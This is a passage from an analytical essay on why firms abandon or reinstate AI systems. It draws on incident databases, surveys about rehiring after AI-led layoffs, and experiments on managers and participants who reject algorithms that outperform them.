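Few owners publicly explained why they had stopped, and those who did usually mentioned harm. Giving up a system on principle looks better than admitting that it was failing commercially, so these statements may conceal the financial motives that Johnson and colleagues suspect.

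### Why incident records and practitioners give different reasons

Chappidi and Singh collected cases from two sources, and the reasons for abandonment differed greatly between them. One was the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of volunteers' reports of harm and controversy involving algorithms. In October 2025 it had 2,109 entries. The researchers searched each entry's description of the owner's response for words such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal", which left 143 entries. They then removed 52 that did not involve AI or in which the owner had only updated the system or later brought it back. That left 91 abandoned systems, 77 of which had already been in use.

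The other source was an online survey of people who commission, build or monitor AI systems. Chappidi and Singh recruited them through professional networks and analysed 28 responses. Respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that their organisations had continued but, in the respondents' view, should have abandoned.

The table shows how many cases involved each kind of reason. A case can have several reasons. Where the table gives two numbers, the figures in the paper's text and the paper's table differ.

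| Reason | Incident records (91 cases) | Practitioners' cases (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback from users, staff or campaigners | 45 or 48 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Development problems | 23 or 26 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | 3 or 10 | 9 |
| Scarce resources | 4 | 9 |

Most of the discrepancies are too small to matter. The exception is organisational dynamics, such as a change in priorities or a lack of support from senior managers, which played a part in either 3% or 11% of the incident cases. Both figures are far lower than the figure for the practitioners.

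Ethical concerns appear in 89% of the incident cases and 18% of the practitioners' cases. The incident figure is high largely because volunteers add a system to the database when somebody says it has caused harm. They would never add a pricing model that lost money without anyone alleging harm. Critics alleged bias in about half of the 81 ethical cases and raised privacy or security concerns in about half, and journalists and campaigners look for these kinds of problems.

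Practitioners see problems that the public does not, such as missed deadlines, poor data and budget cuts. They were also describing systems at an earlier stage. Of their 12 abandoned systems, only one had clearly reached deployment, two ended during retraining and nine ended before that. An unused system has had little chance to harm anyone, so it is unlikely to end because of a public complaint about harm. The contrast between the two sources therefore reflects both who reported the reasons and when the systems ended.

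Neither source is good evidence of how often firms give up profitable algorithms on principle. The incident records probably overstate the importance of ethics, since a journalist can report a complaint about bias without knowing what the system earned. For example, critics objected that Alpaca, Stanford University's experimental language model, spread misinformation, but when the university withdrew it, its spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it, according to Chappidi and Singh. The practitioners' sample is too small and informal to correct the overstatement, and some respondents may have preferred to describe a technical failure rather than an ethical one.

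The 91 cases make up just over 4% of the database, but this share does not measure how often organisations abandon algorithms. The true rate could be lower, because the database records incidents and leaves out the many systems that cause no controversy. It could also be higher, because a volunteer who reports an incident may never return to record that the owner later withdrew the system.

Most of the practitioners described no formal procedure for deciding whether to build or abandon a system. Five cases went ahead against a respondent's judgement. In one, the respondent had warned that the system might invent information, but the client wanted an AI product first. These cases show that an organisation can keep a system even when someone working on it already believes it should be abandoned, though five are too few to show how common this is.

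### How often abandoned systems return

Chappidi and Singh say organisations are likely to bring back the systems they abandon. They base this partly on entries they had to exclude because the system had not really gone. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh, so its exit was only local. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed the analysis of applicants' faces but kept the rest, which counts as a repair under the definition used here.

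Johnson and colleagues trace a more complicated return involving several owners. PredPol sold software that predicted where crimes would occur. When cities such as Palo Alto dropped it, the company still had contracts with dozens of others, many of them undisclosed. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and stopped calling itself "The Predictive Policing Company". In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, acquired some of its intellectual property and kept versions of the software in use. A police department can therefore stop using an algorithm without ending its use elsewhere, as Zillow did when it left home-buying to Opendoor.

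Neither paper reports how often withdrawn systems came back into use. The exclusions in the incident database give only a rough upper limit on that share. If all 52 excluded entries involved systems that came back or never stopped, they would make up 36% of the 143 apparent withdrawals. The real share must be lower, because some of the 52 had nothing to do with AI. But some of the other 91 systems may have returned since, or returned under names that nobody connected with the original.

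Many practitioners said that their organisations would probably revisit an abandoned project if they had more time, more staff or a better partner, which is consistent with frequent returns to abandoned projects. Three said that buying a system from someone else had turned out to be cheaper or easier. In those cases, the organisation gave up its own software but not the idea of automating the work.

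Such returns fit the profit reading better than the reversibility reading, unless the new version leaves people with more authority. For example, a firm could bring back a hiring tool that only removes duplicate applications and let recruiters judge the candidates. Researchers who record only whether a system returned will miss that difference.

### What surveys about AI and jobs can measure

News reports about firms abandoning AI often treat four quantities as if they were the same.

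| Quantity | What it can show about revocation |
|---|---|
| Projects that firms drop before use | Almost nothing, because people never gave up the decision |
| Systems that firms withdraw after use | The most, if the source also records who makes the decision next |
| Jobs that firms cut and later refill | Something, if the new employee takes over decisions from the system |
| Firms that stop using AI altogether | Little, because many uses of AI involve no delegated decision |

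The practitioners' survey mainly covers projects dropped before use, and the incident records mainly cover systems withdrawn after they were in use. Most of the newer evidence is about refilled jobs, but a firm can refill jobs without withdrawing the algorithm. Commonwealth Bank, for example, kept 45 employees and also kept its voice bot. A firm can also withdraw a system without hiring anyone if the people who used to do the work are still there, as was probably the case at McDonald's drive-throughs.

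A firm may also refill a post so that someone can check an algorithm's output, and none of the surveys below records whether that person makes the final decision.

### Employers who say they refilled jobs

Firms do not always announce when they reverse job cuts, and Bussewitz notes that it is hard to know how common reversals are. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told her that a company whose shareholders had welcomed the cuts may prefer to undo them quietly. An anonymous survey can reach such companies, which a collection of public cases would miss.

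The most widely quoted figures come from Robert Half, a recruitment firm. In July 2026 it found that 32% of American hiring managers whose organisations had eliminated positions because of AI later reinstated the same or similar roles (Hong, 2026, *'AI rebounding'*). In its Canadian survey of 1,365 hiring managers, 34% of those who had cut positions after implementing AI had done the same (Canadian HR Reporter, *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*).

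Robert Half has published two incompatible versions of the result. *Navigating the AI era* gives it as 3 in 10 of those who eliminated positions, whereas *The AI hiring paradox* applies the same figure to employers in general. The difference is large. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 senior managers by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, 39% had made redundancies after introducing AI, according to HRreview's *AI regret*. If the share was similar among Robert Half's respondents, 3 in 10 of those who had cut jobs would be only about 12% of all employers. The narrower version, which Information Age and other news outlets reported, is more likely to be right because its wording matches the Canadian survey.

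Small changes in wording also affect the rehiring figures. TechSpot cites a Robert Half figure of 29% for companies that had rehired for exactly the same roles, with the highest rates in finance (44%) and human resources (35%). If the wording is "same or similar" roles, a manager can also count a job that has changed considerably, perhaps because an AI system now does half of it.

The managers' reasons suggest that many of these reinstatements did not take decisions back from an algorithm. In the United States, 40% said the job had needed institutional knowledge or context that AI could not replace, and 38% said AI had required more human oversight and quality control than expected. In those cases, people may have taken decisions back. But 39% said demand had grown, so their firms may have hired people to work alongside an algorithm that was performing well.

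In Canada, 37% said their teams had never fully or consistently adopted the AI tools. If so, their firms had cut jobs expecting automation that did not happen, and people had kept making many of the decisions. A third mentioned burnout or strain among the remaining staff. The Canadian percentages add up to 289%, so respondents chose nearly three reasons each on average, and the figures do not show which one mattered most.

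Robert Half earns money when firms hire, and its page on AI and the workforce also promotes its staffing services. Its figures may still be accurate, but the firm benefits if employers believe they have cut too many jobs.

Other surveys give much higher figures. Careerminds, which helps dismissed workers find new jobs, polled 600 human resources professionals who had carried out layoffs in the previous year, according to Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*. Among organisations that had made AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had rehired for between a quarter and a half of the roles, and another 35.6% for more than half. The combined 68% is twice Robert Half's figure, even though Robert Half presumably counted organisations that restored only one post. Half of the respondents said their organisations had rehired within six months. A firm that refills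 most of the posts it cut so quickly may have misjudged its needs from the start, or may have blamed AI for a cut it made for other reasons.

Regret is a weaker sign than rehiring that a firm has withdrawn an algorithm. In Orgvue's survey, 55% of the managers whose firms had made redundancies admitted mistakes. HRreview reports that the mistakes were about which redundancies to make, while Canadian HR Reporter says the managers thought making redundancies was the wrong decision. A manager who dismissed the wrong accountant might still think the firm was right to make redundancies. Only 39% of the managers surveyed were at firms that had made such cuts, so those who admitted mistakes were about 21% of the whole sample.

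### Workers who say their employers asked them back

SHL, which sells tests for assessing employees, had a research firm survey 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in Britain online in June and July 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026). In the United States, 19% said an employer had laid them off or replaced them with AI and then asked them to come back, compared with 13% in Britain.

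Hong's headline presents the American result as nearly 20% of workers replaced by AI, but the figure is a percentage of all workers surveyed. The United States has roughly 160 million employed people, so taken literally, the survey's 19% would mean that about 30 million had lost their jobs to AI and been invited back.

The SHL figure is very hard to believe. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,836 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 and another 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026, according to Hong. The SHL figure is about 170 times that total. Employers surely leave many AI-related cuts unannounced or give other reasons for them, but probably not on that scale. Sampling error, at about five percentage points, cannot explain the gap either. Some respondents may have counted a change of duties or a lost freelance contract, and some people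 who answer online surveys click through without reading carefully.

SHL's questions about the terms of a return are more useful because they concern the return cost. Of those who said they had been asked back, 51% would want a substantial pay rise, 42% written guarantees of job security and 40% an explanation of how AI would affect their work. Only 8% would refuse under any circumstances. If these answers are sincere, firms can usually get people back soon after dismissing them, but on better terms than before. However, people often ask for more in a survey than they accept in a negotiation, and being asked back does not mean they were rehired.

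### Payroll records of people who returned

Company records avoid the problem of unreliable answers. Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs* stresses that its findings come from what companies did, without relying on managers' memories or beliefs. Visier, which sells workforce analytics software, examined records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees later returned to the same employer. That figure counts returns within 15 months, in data from 2018 to 2024, according to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*.

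Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion than Visier's records support. The records cover layoffs of every kind, mostly from before employers began to blame AI for large numbers of job cuts. The share of laid-off workers who returned to their old employer had been fairly stable since 2018 and had recently risen a little, but Visier's researcher Andrea Derler told Axios that the data could not show why. Visier's figure is most useful as a baseline. About one in twenty laid-off workers returned even when AI had little to do with the layoffs, so a few returns at a company that automated do not show that its algorithm failed.

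The figures from these sources range from 5% to 68% largely because they count different things.

| Source | Group | Result | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half | Employers that cut jobs after adopting AI | About 3 in 10 restored some | Recruitment |
| Careerminds | Employers that made AI-led layoffs | 68% rehired for at least a quarter of the roles | Help for dismissed workers |
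| SHL | All workers surveyed in two countries | 16% said an employer replaced them and asked them back | Tests for employees |
| Visier | People laid off for any reason | 5.3% returned to the same employer | Workforce software |

If 100 firms each cut 100 jobs and 32 of them each restore ten, then 32% of the firms have rehired, but only 3.2% of the jobs have come back. If the firms fill half of the restored jobs with new people, only 1.6% of the dismissed workers have returned. In a headline, the same reversals would seem ten times more common if counted by firm rather than by job.

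This arithmetic could reconcile Visier's figure with Robert Half's, but probably not with Careerminds'. If 35.6% of organisations refilled more than half of the roles and 32.7% refilled at least a quarter, the average organisation refilled at least 26% of them. The proportion of returning workers could then be as low as 5% only if new recruits filled most of those posts. Firms may also be more likely to regret AI-led layoffs than others, or respondents to the Careerminds survey may have overstated how much they had rehired.

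### Forecasts of rehiring

Some of the most quoted numbers are predictions. Gartner, a research and advisory company, surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and found that only 20% had reduced headcount while adopting AI. According to TechSpot, Gartner separately predicted that half of the businesses that had cut customer service jobs would refill them under new titles by 2027. If one in five organisations had made cuts, the predicted rehiring would involve only one in ten organisations overall.

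In 2026 Gartner added a broader forecast that employers would need to rehire 30% of the workers AI had replaced (Tilo, 2026, *AI rebounding will cost more*). According to SmarterArticles, the deadline is 2029, and a Gartner analyst put the share closer to 40% at large companies. The forecast also implies that employers will manage without the other 70%. Gartner advises companies on technology, and a warning that automation is difficult gives them a reason to seek advice.

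Gartner's competitor Forrester expects employers to reverse half of the layoffs they attribute to AI, according to The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*. But it expects many of the jobs to return abroad or at significantly lower pay. The lower pay appears to conflict with SHL's survey, in which some workers said they would demand a rise. Both could be true if employers hire cheaper people instead of the ones they dismissed.

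A firm that replaces an algorithm with lower-paid workers has still returned the work to people. Lower wages make the human process more profitable, so if firms withdraw algorithms for profit, withdrawals should be more common where cheap labour is available. Klarna, however, planned to replace contractors' agents with better-paid freelancers. Cheaper new workers will also lack much of the knowledge that 40% of the American managers surveyed by Robert Half gave as a reason for restoring a job. The costs of training and errors may then offset the savings in wages, though nobody has measured how large those costs would be.

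### Withdrawals alongside growing use of AI

The reversals took place while firms were expanding their use of AI. By October 2026, employers had attributed more than twice as many job cuts to AI that year as in all of 2025. Even if employers eventually rehire 30% of the people affected, as Gartner predicts, about 85,000 of the 2026 cuts will remain.

Not all of these cuts replaced workers with an algorithm. S&P Global concluded that AI alone could not explain recent job cuts and that other causes often mattered as much or more. Derler called AI a "very convenient explanation for layoffs". If a firm laid people off because sales were weak and blamed AI, it is not withdrawing an algorithm when it rehires. This doubt applies to both the cuts and the rehiring, so it does not favour either reading.

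Robert Half also found that 88% of managers said their teams were using AI, and that 85% of current users were increasing their investment in it, so many of the employers that restored jobs must also have been spending more on AI. Over two years, 54% expected AI to increase the number of jobs at their organisation, while 23% expected a decrease. A manager who expects an increase may add both people and algorithms, in which case restoring a job doesn't show that the firm has lost faith in the technology.

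Statistics on how many firms use AI do not show how many have stopped. When the US Census Bureau estimates the share of businesses that use AI, for example, the change from one period to the next is the share that started minus the share that stopped. If the total rises from 20% to 25%, 6% of all firms might have started and 1% stopped, in which case a twentieth of the original users left. Or 15% might have started and 10% stopped, in which case half of the original users left. Statisticians have to follow the same firms over time to know which happened.

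Even that would not count revocations. A small business that cancels a chatbot it used for drafting emails has stopped using AI but has not taken back any important decision. Ford, where veteran engineers again review designs, would still be counted as a user because it kept its automated tests and cameras. To measure revocation, researchers would have to ask firms, for each decision, whether an algorithm ever made it, who makes it now, and how much the algorithm was earning when the firm withdrew it.

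## Experiments on people who reject algorithms that outperform them

The profit reading assumes that firms can tell whether an algorithm or a person does better. Researchers can test that assumption in experiments, where they know how well each performs and can see who chooses the worse one.

### Betting against a better model

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people could earn money by relying on a statistical model. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read real applicants' test scores, essay ratings, work experience and similar details, then forecast how each applicant had ranked among classmates on a mix of grades, reputation and career success. The model used the same details to forecast each applicant's rank.

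The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the correct answers, one saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the answers, one did both, and one did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten applicants. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the correct answer and could not switch partway through.

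In another task, people could earn a single bonus of up to $1 for forecasting how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The model did better than people at both tasks.

| | Business school applicants | Airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 361 | 1,036 |
| Average error, people | 26.6 percentiles | 8.3 places |
| Average error, model | 22.1 percentiles | 4.3 places |
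| Average bonus from people's forecasts | $1.38 | $0.30 |
| Average bonus from the model's forecasts | $1.78 | $0.49 |

People who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, in all four experiments that made this comparison. Those who saw both the model's forecasts and human forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. Seeing humans make mistakes did not significantly reduce willingness to bet on human forecasts.

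Participants may have expected too much of the model. In the airline task, those without practice expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. They also overrated themselves, expecting to get about 17 right and getting two. But practice lowered participants' confidence in the model and barely changed their confidence in themselves.

Dietvorst and colleagues had found weaker effects in some similar studies, so they repeated the airline experiment with the larger sample shown in the table. Among people who had seen the model win, the drop was statistically significant only in the larger version. Some people in that version thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast. Of these, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it at work, compared with 55% if they had.

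The other 45% chose their own forecasts over those of a model they rated more highly, at least on that measure. Some of them may have wanted to be in charge, which is the kind of motive the reversibility interpretation depends on. But a wrong choice cost them only about 20 cents on average, so the experiment cannot show how much they would have paid to be in charge.

### A little control, and trust in advice

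In three experiments reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Many more chose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, even slightly, and they performed better as a result. A firm whose managers distrust a good system may therefore be able to keep it by letting them override it.

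Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite tendency. Their participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The two findings are compatible because people who only receive advice have not seen the adviser fail. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than other people did.

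Together, the experiments suggest that a firm could adopt an algorithm too eagerly and then abandon it too quickly after its managers see it make mistakes. This is a guess about how managers behave, because nobody in the experiments was running a firm.

### Managers who overrule the machine

Field studies come closer to firms' decisions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms hiring for similar routine service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they chose.

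Branches adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. The longer stays were valuable because the median worker left after 99 days, and firms spent weeks of that time on paid training.

Managers made an exception when they hired an applicant the test rated yellow while a green one went unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, they made 22% of the possible exceptions. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. This suggests that managers weren't making exceptions because they had useful information the test missed, since those who made the most exceptions should then have found the best workers. The test lengthened stays by just over 25% at branches with an average exception rate,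 but by only about 9% at branches one standard deviation above average.

Some applicants whom managers had passed over started work in a later month, so their stays could be compared directly with those of the people chosen ahead of them. Green and yellow applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed 12% to 14% longer than the red one did. Output data for about a quarter of the hires gave no sign that exceptions made up for shorter stays by bringing in more productive workers.

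These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where every green applicant turned the job down. The result held among groups of applicants with enough greens to fill every vacancy, which makes that explanation less likely. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs.

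Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, tested what happened when merchants at a car parts retailer could override a software tool's stocking decisions. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature and declining ones.

This is probably because the software has little sales history to learn from for a newer part, whereas a merchant may know which car models will soon need it. For an older part, the sales records already contain most of what the merchant knows. Raymond found a similar pattern among property investors, where people bought the houses whose good qualities were missing from the records. The retailer would have done best by giving merchants control of only the growing products and leaving the rest to the software.

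At Zalando, a European online retailer, algorithms price the vast majority of products, while managers monitor the prices and can override them, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues. Zillow's managers allegedly used similar powers to raise the algorithm's offers on homes.

The firms that Hoffman and colleagues studied kept much of the benefit of the hiring test even though their managers often ignored it. If the firms had scrapped the test because managers distrusted it, they would have lost all of that benefit.

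### The interviewer that recruiters expected to fail

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI voice agent at a recruitment company that fills customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, they randomly assigned 40,103 of 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with the AI, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and the rest to a choice between the two. The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was not human. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

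Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.7% received an offer, compared with 8.7% of those assigned to a person. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be in it after a month. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to last the month. This suggests that recruiters had not merely become more lenient, since the extra hires should then have been worse. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), a revised version of the paper, also reports that the hires were no less productive, and attributes the gains partly to the AI's consistency across interviews.

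After the experiment, the company asked 173 of its recruiters to predict the results. Sixty-one per cent expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality. Forty-eight per cent expected fewer of the applicants it interviewed to stay in their jobs, and only 13% expected more to stay. Most of the recruiters had already evaluated AI-led interviews, so working with the system had not corrected their view of it. Where they had to record scores, they had rated the AI's interviews slightly higher than their own, at 2.01 out of 3 against 1.90. They may have judged the AI harshly because it threatened their work, since only 12% thought AI would mostly benefit them.

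The AI probably outperformed human interviewers, but the experiment did not measure the company's profit. Recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted, and the median time from application to first day at work rose from 19 days to 22. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview cost about $2.48 at local wages and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the supplier's price. At the top price, the AI would have been worth using only if better hiring covered the extra cost. After the study, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the company.

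The AI also took over only the gathering of information, and people still made the hiring decisions. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that the technology currently suits high-volume, structured jobs best. Some employers delegate more. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports that employers now widely use AI to assess interview answers too.

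### When applicants and customers object

An accurate algorithm can still underperform if it drives away good applicants or customers, and a firm that withdraws it in that case may be doing so to protect its profits.

Applicants in the Philippines mostly did not object to AI interviews. Of those offered a choice, 78% chose the AI, perhaps because it could interview them at any hour, and only 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to a machine. Reactions have been less favourable in other settings. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites earlier studies in which people perceived fairness and control differently in highly automated interviews than in other kinds.

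People also agree more readily to be interviewed by an AI than to let it decide. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) presented 1,919 people with hypothetical hiring processes. In some, the AI decided alone, and in others it screened applicants or made a suggestion before a person decided. The less right people thought an employer had to decide in the way described, the more inclined they were to withdraw their applications (correlation −0.46). These were responses to imaginary employers, and people who need a job may act differently.

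### From individuals to boards

A board of directors is better placed than a laboratory participant to judge an algorithm. It can review thousands of decisions instead of 15, hire analysts to study them, and compare the firm's results with its rivals'. Directors are also usually choosing between an algorithm and someone else's judgement. Participants in the 2015 experiments seemed more willing to bet on the model in that situation than when the alternative was their own forecasts.

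But an algorithm's contribution can fail to show up in profit figures. *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) points out that experiments find large gains on individual tasks, but these need not carry over to the whole firm's results. A board that cannot see the algorithm's effect in the accounts may have to ask the staff who work with it. At the Philippine recruitment company, most of those staff would have said the algorithm's interviews were worse.

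A spectacular failure can also influence people more than performance figures do. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe pricing software that listed a textbook at $23 million, and another program that priced thousands of products at a penny and cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A chief executive will remember such an incident longer than a table of prices that the software set correctly.

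Reacting to one failure can still be sensible. Suppose an algorithm makes 20,000 errors a year, people would make 30,000, and each error costs $50. The algorithm then saves $500,000 a year. If one of its errors causes a scandal that costs $300,000 in lost business, the firm should keep the algorithm, but if the scandal costs $700,000 every year, it should use people instead. A chief executive who looks only at the scandal cannot tell which case applies. The risk of a rare loss that could bankrupt the firm, which worried Zillow's Barton, is a stronger reason to withdraw a system that is usually right.

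Mistaken overrides of algorithms are therefore well documented, and firms probably also make the mistake of abandoning whole systems. The evidence for this second mistake is indirect, because none of the companies discussed here, including Zillow and Amazon, clearly made it.

### Whether a mistaken exit would last

How long a firm could keep making such a mistake depends on how much the mistake costs compared with what the firm can afford to lose. Using the car parts experiment as a rough guide, a firm with $10 million in annual profit would lose 5.77% of it, leaving about $9.4 million, and could survive. But in the earlier example with lower prices, a firm that went back to having people make the decisions would lose money and have to automate again or close.

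A firm can also discover that rejecting the model was a mistake, because its executives, unlike laboratory participants, see competitors profit from using it. Software suppliers are also eager to tell them about it. The firm may still delay switching back if the advantage is too small to justify the cost.

Customers who value human work could make it profitable for firms to return to people. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built an experimental market for computer games in which they varied whether people were involved in making a game and what buyers knew about it. They gave human producers several advantages, for example by handicapping the games that AI made alone. They suggest that familiarity between individual producers and buyers might do more to create a preference for human work than disclosing who made a product. A local shop might offer that familiarity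 more easily than a large company whose customers never meet its staff.

Aversion to algorithms would probably also fade if algorithms became much better than people. Dietvorst and colleagues expect that people would keep using a model with a large enough advantage, even after seeing it err. Fewer firms should then abandon algorithms by mistake as the algorithms improve, and those that still did would face more profitable competitors.
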